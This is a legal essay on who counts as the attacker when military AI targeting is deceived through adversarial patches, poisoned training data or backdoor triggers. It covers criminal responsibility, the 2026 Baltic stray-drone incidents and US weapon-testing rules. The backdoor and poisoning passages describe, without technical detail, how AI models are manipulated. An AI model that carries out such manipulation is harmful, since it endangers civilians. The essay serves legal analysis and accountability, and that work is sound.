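The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A printed pattern is not violent in itself, but it can have violent effects, and lawyers have increasingly considered an act's effects since the spread of cyber operations.

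Which side counts as the attacker determines each side's duties. The attacker must check that its target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military gain. The other side has lighter duties. It must distinguish civilians from combatants, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect those under its control from the effects of attacks. According to Kwik, these duties already rule out a deception that will obviously send a weapon on a rampage through a crowded street. But only the attacker has to weigh civilian harm against military gain, so if each army thinks the other is the attacker, neither will do it.

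One side's breach does not release the other. An army whose enemy unlawfully endangers civilians must still take its own precautions.

Most deception in war is lawful. Camouflage, decoys and false signals are ruses, which the law permits unless they break another rule. Defense One (2025) describes an exercise in which one commander scattered decoy guns and imitation troop signatures across the range. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real, and its guns gave away their own positions by firing at them. More than half of its fire units were soon out of action. In a real war, this ruse would not be unlawful merely because it deceived software.

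Perfidy is unlawful deception. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely leading them to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. The classic example is faking surrender to open fire. A patch that makes software overlook the soldier wearing it is camouflage. If the patch instead makes the software label the soldier as Red Cross staff, and the soldier then walks up and opens fire, that looks much more like perfidy.

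But it is unclear whether fooling a machine counts as leading anyone to believe something. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the rule against perfidy as protecting humans, because a machine only executes its program. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Kwik, White and Velenczei took a broader view. They imagine uncrewed carriers that broadcast the codes of a medical convoy, so that the defenders' software holds its fire, and then release armed drones. For them, it is enough that the false signal made the software behave as the law requires towards protected people. Otherwise, the armies that program their weapons most carefully to spare ambulances would be the easiest to exploit, and would have a reason to stop doing so.

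The broader reading is more convincing because it protects real ambulances, but it still leaves a problem of proof. The deceiver may know that the patch works without knowing which label the enemy's software gives it. A state could also say that its own system had learned the trick without anyone intending it.

### Kwik's test for when deception is an attack

Kwik's proposal turns on what the deceiver wanted and what they could foresee. It sorts deceptions into five strategies:

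| What the deceiver is after | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its own side | Software trained to take friendly tanks for hostile ones | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | Toy turtles that software takes for rifles | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its shots on anything else | Banners that draw fire towards buildings | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
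| The weapon overlooks soldiers or equipment | Patches on uniforms | Normally not |
| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | Training data that degrades the software | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |

When the deception is an attack, the deceiver takes on the attacker's duties. Someone who turns an enemy's weapon against the enemy's own tanks must therefore check that the targets are tanks, consider who is nearby, and choose a moment when few civilians are around.

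A deceiver who wants only to use up the enemy's ammunition may not care whether the shots hit trees or buses. In Kwik's view, the deceiver is still responsible if they could foresee the shots hitting people or property.

Time and distance matter because they make harm harder to foresee. Suppose an intruder alters training data to make a weapon more likely to fire, and the enemy won't use the weapon for another month. The intruder doesn't know where it will fly or who will be there, so Kwik thinks it unreasonable to require the intruder to calculate civilian harm. Harm from a backdoor is easier to foresee, because the intruder trains the software to respond to a secret trigger, then chooses when and where to show it the trigger. Kwik considers backdoors the most likely of these methods to count as attacks.

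Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, in which a group of experts gave their non-binding view of the law. Under the manual, a person who deliberately directs an enemy's weapon at a chosen target, or intends it to strike indiscriminately, takes over responsibility from the weapon's user. A person who only foresees that it will become indiscriminate may breach the lighter duties, but the attacker's duties stay with the user. Kwik would transfer the attacker's duties in that case too, because the user may have no way of noticing the deception before people die.

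### A hidden tank and a bus that looks like one

The first case is a pattern that makes the drone's software overlook a real tank. It makes the weapon less violent, so under Kwik's test it is normally a countermeasure, like a camouflage net. Some lawyers would call it an attack if it did enough damage to the enemy's operations. That label would change little, because hiding a tank seldom puts civilians at extra risk and the precautions would be easy to take.

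The exception, as with the hidden radar, is a drone that attacks the best match it can find and so goes after a lorry instead. A tank crew could foresee this only if they knew something about the drone's programming, for instance because they had captured one and learned from its software that it always picks a target. Their pattern would then count as a deception that wastes an enemy's shots, and in a busy area they would have to consider who else was on the road.

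If the soldier put the pattern on the bus to get the passengers killed and embarrass the brigade, the soldier's side has used the brigade's drone to attack civilians. Kwik's test gives the same result as for the turtles, and the soldier may have committed a war crime.

Suppose instead that the soldier put patterns on every large vehicle in the district only to make the drones waste their warheads. The soldier didn't want the bus passengers to be harmed but could easily foresee that they would be. Under Kwik's test this is still an attack, and probably an indiscriminate one. Under the Oslo Manual the answer depends on whether the soldier intended indiscriminate strikes or only expected them, so the passengers' protection would depend on a very fine distinction.

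Finally, suppose the soldier put the pattern on a wreck in an empty field, and a family took shelter inside the wreck a week later. The soldier had no reason to expect that, so it was an ordinary decoy and the brigade remains the attacker.

In all of these versions, the brigade must monitor its drones, make them hard to fool and step in when it sees something wrong. Kwik limits these duties to deceptions that the brigade could foresee and identify. The enemy alone may therefore be responsible for a strike on the first bus, while the brigade shares responsibility for a strike on the second.

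The test is hard to apply to swarms. In a Lieber Institute post, Kwik describes an enemy who slips false members into a swarm that has no central controller. The effects may be too chaotic for either side to predict, even if it tried. If nobody could foresee the harm, a test based on foresight gives no way to decide who had the main duty to prevent it. This case is more plausibly a real responsibility gap than Sparrow's bomber, though an army that cannot predict the swarm's behaviour and still releases it near a town has arguably been careless already.

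Kwik also admits that a deceiver's state of mind is hard to prove. Investigators can infer some of it from the method, since planting a backdoor, for example, has to be deliberate. But the deceiver can peel off a pattern as soon as it has worked, and the weapon's owner then holds most of the remaining evidence. Kwik therefore expects the test to help mainly people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act.

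### Boothby's narrower view

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, welcomed Kwik's research in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) and called his own response preliminary. If a defender takes complete control of an incoming missile and uses it to cause death or damage on the other side, there is a strong argument that the defender has become the attacker. If the defender only knocks the missile off course without choosing a new target, the violent act still belongs to the state that fired it. Boothby leaves open the many cases in between.

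In earlier work that Kwik discusses, Boothby called the deflection a parry, as in fencing. The two lawyers differ most clearly when a defender jams a missile knowing that a town lies beyond the target. In Boothby's view, a defender who has not tried to use the missile as a weapon has not attacked anyone, while Kwik considers it an attack if harm to the town was reasonably foreseeable.

Boothby's rule is easier to apply in the few seconds that a missile crew has, and it does not make defenders responsible for missiles they never wanted. But a defender could repeatedly deflect missiles towards a town without having to ask whether the harm there was excessive. Under Kwik's rule the defender must ask, and the answer would often still favour jamming, for example when the missile is heading for a hospital surrounded by farmland. Boothby's rule seems more workable for rushed defence against a missile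 already in flight, while the soldier who has a whole afternoon to apply patterns has time to follow Kwik's.

Boothby also raises questions that neither approach settles. One concerns responsibility between states when a missile falls on a third country. Another is whether criminal law can sensibly apply when one state's weapon selects a target by itself and the other state's automated defence interferes with it, causing the weapon to strike civilians.

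### What makes it a crime

Deciding which side was the attacker is not enough to convict anyone of a war crime. A conviction normally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake involves neither. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recounts an objection by the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who points out that a soldier who kills civilians by accident is not a war criminal either. Heller asks why an accident involving an autonomous weapon should be any worse if that outcome is legally acceptable.

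This argument is hard to rebut for a single accident. But an enemy can use a pattern that works against every drone with the same software, and each time the people who launched the drone may truthfully say they did not intend the result.

Some legal systems accept a weaker form of intent, in which a person foresees a risk and goes ahead regardless. Marta Bo, whose research Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises, concludes that even this would often be missing when people work with such weapons, because the technology changes what they are in a position to know. Four people might nevertheless face charges over the bus:

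| Person | The case for a war crime is strong if they | Carelessness that may fall short of one |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Launched the drone knowing that it would hit civilians | Ignored reports of patterns on vehicles |
| Operator | Recognised the bus, could have stopped the drone and let it go on | Trusted the label without looking at the video |
| Developer | Built in a fault so that the weapon would kill civilians | Trained the software on data that nobody had checked |
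| Intruder | Steered the drone into the bus | Pushed the drone off course without looking at what lay beyond |

### Commanders and operators

Military commanders can be held criminally responsible for their own orders and for failing to control their troops. Under command responsibility, they answer for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because it includes "should have known", this is one of the few rules in international criminal law that punishes carelessness.

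Command responsibility is hard to apply to a drone. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and Rethinking SLIC, a research project on international crimes, notes that a robot might be unable to commit one because it lacks a guilty mind. The commander may also have had no way to foresee the harm. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) rejects the idea that a commander who has read a system's specifications should have known what it would do, since a fast autonomous system may give no warning before the harm occurs.

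Both difficulties shrink when people are involved and the problem recurs. Operators who keep letting drones dive on vehicles they can see are buses are human subordinates who may be committing crimes, and the rule was made for a commander who ignores their videos. Kwik argues similarly that, under the general duty of care, commanders may trust their own army's review of a weapon but must stay alert to signs in the field that the enemy has found a way to fool the weapon.

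*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) covers the operator's case with almost the same example. A weapon set to attack a tank goes after a bus full of civilians, and the operator does not stop it. The post considers whether it matters if the operator never noticed the danger or noticed it and carried on. It should matter a great deal, because an operator who saw passengers through the windows made a choice, while one who had ten seconds, a grainy picture and a label reading "tank" probably made a mistake. If jamming blocked the stop command, the operator did everything they could.

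### Developers and intruders

Developers are less directly involved in the harm, and an honest warning reduces their responsibility further. Sparrow argues that manufacturers who warn the buyer that a weapon may attack the wrong targets are no longer responsible when it does, because the buyer has accepted the risk. That is fair if the warning is specific. A commander learns almost nothing from "may misidentify vehicles", but one who is warned that the drone labels buses as tanks when they have a certain kind of pattern on the roof knows to keep it away from roads.

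Carelessness in development can be ordinary. Kwik mentions that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drone software, which gives outsiders a chance to tamper with the data. An army that approves software built on unchecked data is harder to excuse than one that took every reasonable step and was still caught by a well-hidden backdoor. International criminal law would rarely apply in either case, but a country's own military or civil courts might act.

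The law is clearest when an intruder takes full control. Under the Oslo Manual, someone who seizes a weapon becomes responsible for its use according to how much control they have and for how long. If a hacker takes over the brigade's drone and flies it into the bus, the hacker is the attacker and has the same duties as any pilot. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the International Criminal Court's prosecutor confirmed in December 2025 that the court's founding treaty applies to conduct in cyberspace.

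The hacker may be hard to find. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, observes that cyber operations hide who committed the act, that autonomous technology can leave nobody with a guilty mind, and that the two problems make each other worse. A hacker who steers the drone by hand has a guilty mind but may never be identified. If the hacker instead releases a program that looks for drones to hijack and leaves it to run unattended, the hacker may also lack a guilty mind.

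Suppose the hacker and the operator fight for control of the drone during its last eight seconds, each cancelling the other's commands, and it hits the bus while neither is properly flying it. The Oslo Manual concludes that responsibility in such a contest "may be impossible to attribute to either". That is true of those eight seconds, but it does not excuse the hacker for breaking into an armed drone above a road, or the brigade if it launched the drone without replacing a key it knew had been stolen.

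## When a diverted weapon strikes a third country: the Baltic incidents of 2026

Boothby left open who is responsible when a missile knocked off course lands in a third country. In 2026 several governments faced a very similar problem. Ukraine was sending long-range strike drones against Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and some of them came down in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland. All four countries belong to NATO and support Ukraine, but none was fighting in the war. Ukraine blamed Russian interference with the drones' navigation.

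### Eight months of stray drones

On 23 March a drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania. The country's radars had not detected it. According to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, the drone had probably strayed during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. OSW thinks both may have been heading for the port of Ust-Luga.

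Two more drones crashed in Finland on 29 March. The prime minister thought they might be Ukrainian, according to Hubenko's *Finland reports drone crashes, alleges territorial violation* (2026). A third turned up on a frozen Finnish lake two days later. By then, around ten aircraft may have entered Estonian airspace, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is deliberately directing Ukrainian drones into Baltic states* (2026).

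The most serious strike came on 7 May. *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026), by Latvia's Ministry of Defence, reports that three drones crossed the border from Russia, and that two crashed and the third flew out again. The strike damaged four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, and started a fire that firefighters quickly put out. Nobody was hurt. Early accounts placed only one drone at the depot, but Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne* reports that police later confirmed two had hit it.

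On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes this as the first time an allied jet had shot down a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day an alert sent people in Vilnius, including members of parliament, into shelters.

The incidents continued after the spring. NATO jets shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Latvia in June and August, and another drone near the Lithuanian city of Kaunas on 15 September (The Straits Times, *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania*, 2026). On the night of 10–11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and one of them apparently crossed Lithuania from south to north (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO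 jets tried twice that night to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Latvia and Estonia issued drone alerts again on 27 November, and the Latvian military had not identified the origin of the drone it detected (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted at least 15 incidents in the three Baltic countries by 21 May, compared with nine in all of 2025. The count includes Russian drones and is probably too low, because the authorities did not always say how many aircraft had crossed the border. There is no comparable figure for launches. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says only that Ukraine had launched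 hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and that relatively few had strayed.

### How autonomous the drones were

A long-range strike drone can work with little autonomy. In the simplest design, planners enter the coordinates of an oil terminal, and the drone flies there using satellite signals and its motion sensors. Such a drone is semi-autonomous, even if nobody touches the controls for hours.

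The Rēzekne strike led to speculation that the drones were more sophisticated. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, pointed out that both had hit the same place. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he suggests that the drones may have been searching for preprogrammed targets, and that the Latvian tanks resembled ones in Russia. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* describes a similar possibility, in which jamming forced the drones to rely on recognition software that mistook the Latvian tanks for Russian ones.

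The day before Kairišs's remarks appeared, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, gave PBS News an answer that counts against this theory. Schifrin and Kopelev had raised the possibility that the drones were autonomous and had chosen the wrong targets themselves. Braže replied that the two drones investigators had examined "were found not to be those type of drones", and that the details were classified. She did not specify which two. Outsiders cannot check her answer, but it is better evidence than Kairišs's remarks because it rests on an examination of drones, whereas he was reasoning from where they fell.

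A simpler explanation for the shared point of impact is also possible: the two drones had the same destination, and interference shifted both by the same 60 kilometres. This does not explain why they landed on oil tanks, but that could be a coincidence. Other drones hit a chimney or fell in open country, and among a dozen or more strays, one or two may well hit something that looks like a target.

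Even if Kairišs is right, the drones were not necessarily autonomous weapons. Software that compares the camera's view with a picture of one chosen terminal guides the drone to a target that people selected, even when it makes a mistake. The drone would be autonomous only if it could attack any oil tank it found. The public evidence about the Baltic incidents therefore concerns failures of navigation much more than machines choosing targets.

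### What is established and what is alleged

Ukraine has confirmed that many of the drones were its own. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed this for the Rēzekne drones three days after the strike (C4ISRNet, 2026). But some strays may be Russian. Latvia said that of two drones that entered the country on consecutive days in November, one was likely Russian and the other likely Ukrainian (EconoTimes, 2026).

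There is good evidence that Russia interferes with satellite navigation in the region, although Moscow has frequently denied it. In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, says Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. Interference rose sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks, when online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda stopped working because they track buses by GPS.

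Kuliesius put the range of the spoofing at 450 kilometres but did not explain how the regulator had measured it. The method matters because the range depends on the receiver's altitude. These signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them sooner for a low receiver than for a high one. An airliner 12 kilometres up can receive a ground transmitter about 450 kilometres away, but a drone flying at 500 metres would usually lose the signal after roughly 100 kilometres. The drones that hit Rēzekne and Auvere came from the Russian side, a long way from Kaliningrad. If they were flying low, any transmitter that misled them was probably closer. The 36 antennas are therefore strong evidence that Russia spoofs on a large scale, but not that those antennas diverted these drones.

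The evidence about individual flights is thinner. On 30 March Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said an analysis had found that Russian electronic warfare diverted the drones "in some cases", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states’ airspace* (2026). By 10 June he was blaming it for all of them, Stezhensky reports in *Kyiv apologizes as stray drones test allies’ patience and air defense systems*. Ukraine does not appear to have published flight logs or recordings of the signals. Latvia's defence ministry also blamed Russia within a day of the Rēzekne strike, while saying in the same statement that it could not yet confirm the drones' origin.

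In Ukrinform's *Ukraine has intel Russia sending drones toward Baltic states and Finland*, Sybiha also says Ukraine has intelligence that Russia deliberately steers the drones into NATO countries to exploit the incidents for propaganda. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers claims of systematic takeover and deliberate redirection "likely exaggerated" and thinks disrupted navigation explains most cases. The Texas experiments partly support this view, because precise steering proved difficult there.

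Russia would not need precise steering, though, if it only wanted the drones to leave its airspace. Its operators might also know that drones are landing in Latvia and not care. That would be recklessness, which falls between an accident and a deliberate attack and may be the hardest of the three to prove without Russian records.

Russia alleges that the Baltic states opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) traces the claim to 26 March, when Mash, a Kremlin-linked Telegram channel, published a map of supposed flight paths. State television repeated the claim, and senior officials then used it to threaten the Baltic states. In May, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, citing the foreign intelligence service, accused Latvia of letting Ukrainian troops use its territory.

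The three Baltic governments have denied giving Ukraine access to their airspace, and Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) found no independent confirmation of the Russian claim. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung calls the claim implausible because a NATO member would need the alliance's agreement for such an arrangement. This argument is not conclusive, since a government could break the rules in secret. The radar evidence is more persuasive, because Latvia tracked the May drones coming in from Russia, while drones with permission to cross Latvia would be expected to fly towards Russia.

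### Whether Ukraine is responsible

The relevant rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission drafted and which largely reflect customary law. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only if the particular obligation makes it relevant.

A launch by Ukraine's armed forces is clearly an act of Ukraine in law, because armed forces are an organ of the state. Attribution might be different if Russia had taken full control of a drone and flown it to Latvia, like the hacker who flies the brigade's drone into the bus. Feeding a drone a false position falls short of full control, because the drone is still flying the mission Ukraine programmed.

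A state also breaches its neighbour's sovereignty if its military aircraft enter without consent, even by mistake. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia's Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) applied this rule to Russian drones over Poland. The rule should also apply to Ukrainian drones over Latvia, because it does not depend on which side in a war deserves sympathy. Unless Ukraine has a valid defence, it has probably violated the sovereignty of the countries where its drones came down.

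Latvia's government has taken a different public position. Braže told PBS that Ukraine knew Latvian airspace was off limits, "so they haven't violated anything". This does not follow, because a state can violate another's airspace without intending to. Latvia is still free not to press a claim against a country it supports, and it has good political reasons not to.

### Force majeure when the accident keeps happening

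Ukraine's most obvious defence is force majeure, which Article 23 defines as an "irresistible force" or an "unforeseen event" beyond a state's control that makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The International Law Commission's examples include accidental intrusions into foreign airspace. After American military planes entered Yugoslavia in 1946, the United States promised that they would not cross without clearance unless forced to by circumstances such as bad weather, mechanical trouble or loss of direction, which a spoofed drone also suffers.

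The defence is not available if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors. The commission's commentary also excludes situations that result from "neglect or default", even if the injury was accidental. Launching a drone cannot count as neglect by itself, because then the decision to take off would rule out the defence for any aircraft caught in a storm. Neglect has to mean failing to take precautions that were reasonably available.

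Repeated diversions make that failure easier to prove. When the first drone crashed in March, Ukraine could plausibly say it had not expected interference to send one there. By 7 May its drones had landed in four countries. In June Tykhyi acknowledged that incidents were increasing as Ukraine carried out more operations.

Nobody could have predicted which drone would stray, but the total is easier to predict. If one drone in a hundred strays and Ukraine launches a thousand, it should expect about ten to stray, even if they stray in clusters because one transmitter misleads several at once. After the first few incidents, Ukraine can hardly call the next one unforeseen.

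Foreseeability alone does not rule out the defence, which also covers irresistible forces, and Ukraine cannot switch off Russia's transmitters. But it must also have been materially impossible for Ukraine to keep its drones out of its neighbours' airspace. Ukraine could choose routes further from the borders, fit better motion sensors or cameras that recognise the terrain, or program a safer default action for a drone that detects a navigation fault. These measures would be expensive, shorten the drones' range or reduce the number of successful strikes, but that does not make them impossible.

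Some of the larger errors might also have been detectable. At the slow drift of 1 metre a second in the earlier example, a drone would need eleven hours to stray 40 kilometres, the distance from the Russian border to Rēzekne. The real error probably grew much faster, making it easier to detect. No public information shows whether these drones checked for such errors. Even a drone that detects spoofing may be unable to determine its position, so it may have no safe place to go.

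Force majeure therefore looks like a reasonable defence for the first crashes and a weak one for those in November. Ukraine could strengthen it by showing that it had changed its drones or routes after each incident, and that Russia had defeated the changes.

Necessity may suit Ukraine's situation better, because it covers a state that knowingly breaks an obligation in order to escape a grave and imminent danger. Just Security rejects this defence for Russia, partly because Russia created the danger by invading Ukraine. That objection does not apply to Ukraine, but Ukraine would have to show that flying near the Baltic states was the only way to protect itself and did not seriously impair their essential interests. According to Just Security, armed drones entering a country plainly harm its security, which would count against Ukraine as much as against Russia.

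If no defence succeeds, Ukraine owes reparation. This can mean repairing the damage, paying compensation or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as a formal apology. Even a successful plea of force majeure leaves open whether a state should pay for the material loss.

### Russia's share

Russia can be responsible as well as Ukraine. Just Security argues that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty if its interference was a significant cause of the drones' entry, even if it did not mean to divert them there. The legal argument is persuasive, but it depends on proving that interference diverted each drone. It also applies to Ukraine, whose decision to launch the drones was another significant cause.

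| Legal issue | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | Its forces launched the drones | Its forces jammed or spoofed them, if the accusation is true |
| Did it violate sovereignty? | Probably, even without intent | Probably, if interference caused the entry |
| Can it plead force majeure? | Plausibly at first, less so with each incident | Hardly, because it chose to interfere |
| Can it plead necessity? | Arguably, but the conditions are strict | No, because it started the war |
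| What evidence would help most? | Planned routes, flight logs and records of precautions | Transmitter logs and recordings of the signals |

It is less clear whether Russia also used force against the Baltic states. The UN Charter prohibits force "against" another state, and an article in Just Security interprets that word as implying a purpose. Governments have generally not treated stray munitions as uses of force. But the article argues that Russia might meet the purpose requirement if it knew, or should have known, that it was likely to send armed drones into neighbouring countries and took no precautions. The incidents in March should have alerted its operators to the danger, and warning the neighbours would have taken little effort.

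The argument from foreseeability is awkward for Ukraine's supporters. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*, written after the Galați strike, asks whether the same reasoning would make Ukraine responsible for using force when Russia redirects its weapons. It suggests that the other side's interference might break the connection in both cases, but does not decide the question. It also finds that governments have avoided calling the Latvian and Romanian incidents uses of force. When a Ukrainian air-defence missile crashed in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary-general said that it was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia bore responsibility because it had started the war. That political judgement about the war as a whole does not settle which state owes compensation for the missile.

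The law of neutrality may be stricter on Russia. It protects the territory of countries outside a war, but a group of experts on cyber operations concluded that foreseeable side effects must be weighed against a warring state's need to fight effectively. Just Security applies that approach to the drones and calls the case close, but finds against Russia because protecting neutral countries from physical harm is central to the law of neutrality.

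### The sea drone at Constanța

A Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța on 5 June. The incident raises the same legal issues, but Ukraine says jamming had caused its operators to lose control of the drone the day before. *Romania dispatch* (Coca-Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the drone self-detonated near an oil terminal and that the authorities evacuated more than 1,300 people from nearby beaches.

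If Ukraine's account is right, its operators knew that something had gone wrong, which the operators of a spoofed drone may not realize, and they had hours to warn the countries in the drifting boat's path. Ukraine's responsibility therefore depends heavily on when and how fully it warned Romania.

Ukraine's responsibility also depends on what the drone was programmed to do when it lost contact. Ukraine, not Russia, made that choice, and anyone designing a naval drone for this war must expect jamming. A drone could sink itself in open water or disarm its warhead, although the enemy might then recover it. If Ukraine programmed the drone to explode without considering where it might have drifted, Ukraine would find it hard to plead force majeure, even if jamming caused the loss of control.

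Coca-Constantinescu thinks the law of armed conflict has no settled answer when one side's interference sends the other side's weapon into a neutral country. How the two sides should divide the blame is indeed unsettled, but the rules on state responsibility at least identify the facts that matter, and Ukraine holds most of the evidence about its own precautions.

### Who faced consequences

Ukraine has apologised repeatedly. On 30 March it apologised to the Baltic states and to Finland, and in Finland's case it called Russian jamming the "most likely cause", according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises to Finland over drone incident* (2026). After the Rēzekne strike, Sybiha initially promised an apology if investigators confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and that electronic warfare had diverted them. Ukraine apologised again, to Estonia, after the shootdown on 19 May. An apology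 can be a form of reparation, but these apologies blamed Russia and did not admit that Ukraine had broken the law.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia is publicly known to have paid compensation. The physical damage was modest, and the Baltic governments have preferred to blame Moscow. After the Rēzekne incident, Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires even though the drones were Ukrainian. Latvian police opened a criminal case and passed it to the State Security Service. Lithuania announced a joint investigation with Ukraine into the first crash. Braže's refusal to discuss the examined drones suggests that much of what these inquiries may have established will stay secret.

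Most of the practical changes that governments have made public concern warning and interception. Tykhyi said that Ukraine had set up hotlines with its partners and had sometimes warned them that a drone was off course. Ukraine knew about some diversions in time to report them, but apparently could not always stop the drones. It also offered to send expert teams. Latvia added sensors along its eastern border, and Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* reports that Latvia was considering buying light attack aircraft to hunt drones. Changes to the drones themselves are harder to confirm, and it is unclear whether the long-range drones flying past the Baltic states have a self-destruct mechanism like the one in Ukraine's planned protocol with Romania.

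Shooting down a drone can endanger people on the ground through falling wreckage or stray missiles. Latvia's defence ministry says that NATO pilots may fire only after identifying a drone by sight, and only if they are certain that firing will not endanger civilians. Under these rules, however, a drone may fly on towards people whom nobody can warn in time. When a drone crossed Lithuania in November, the head of the country's crisis centre mentioned poor weather as one possible reason why the jets had not shot it down, according to Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026).

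The political consequences were clearest in Latvia, which had neither launched the drones nor interfered with them. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, had lost her trust and the public's, and called on him to resign. Sprūds resigned on 10 May, saying he wanted to keep the armed forces out of a political campaign. His departure set off a coalition crisis, and Siliņa resigned a few days later. A new government took office on 28 May. Latvian politicians had to answer for failing to stop the drones, but Ukraine had still not given the public a detailed account of its precautions, nor had Russia given one of its transmissions.

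## What governments require before a weapon is fielded

The public does not know what interference Ukraine's long-range drones had to withstand in tests before they flew. The United States has published its requirements in a 2023 Department of Defense directive, much of which is about ensuring that a weapon still behaves properly when someone tries to make it fail.

### What the US directive asks of designers and testers

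Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the brigade's drone, testers would have to play an enemy who watches the first flights, moves the decoys and then jams the link at the worst moment. A few flights past a plywood radar in a quiet field would not be enough. These requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, however the army buys them.

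The weapon also needs anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, and testers must attack its software repeatedly. The level of protection should depend on how much harm an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. The armed services must make any artificial intelligence in the weapon resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". The relevant staff must be able to understand, explain and audit the technology and its data sources. This would help an inquiry, but the directive does not specifically require a tamper-evident record.

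Before fielding a weapon, the Pentagon must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For example, if an enemy finds a roof pattern that makes a drone mistake buses for tanks, the brigade using it will want new recognition software within days. But an intruder may be able to use the same update channel, and each update makes the drone slightly different from the version that testers examined.

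The directive therefore requires tests after each change to check that safety features still work and to look for new operating states. The brigade's drone, for example, could have states for searching, waiting for an answer, attacking and flying home. If an update let it go straight from waiting to attacking when it loses its link, that would change the table of permitted moves between states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order a new test of the whole weapon. An army that wanted to change the drone's default action quickly could not skip the tests without breaking a written rule.

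### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

A modified version of an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those officials approved for the original.

The directive applies this rule to modified versions and variants, so a literal reader could conclude that the old approval still stands if the enemy starts using a new pattern and the drone has not changed. The service would still have to monitor the weapon and decide whether it needed more testing, but that decision might never reach the senior officials. On a stricter reading, the officials never approved the drone for use against the new pattern. That reading makes more sense, because an enemy can make a weapon less reliable without anyone modifying it.

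Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt from this review, though all exempt weapons must still be tested. Mines, unarmed drones and cyber capabilities fall outside the directive altogether. The directive would therefore not cover a program that hijacks enemy drones without supervision, even if the program could steer an armed drone into a bus.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver formally leaves the testing duties in place, but it removes the senior officials' check that the testing was done. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report every waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

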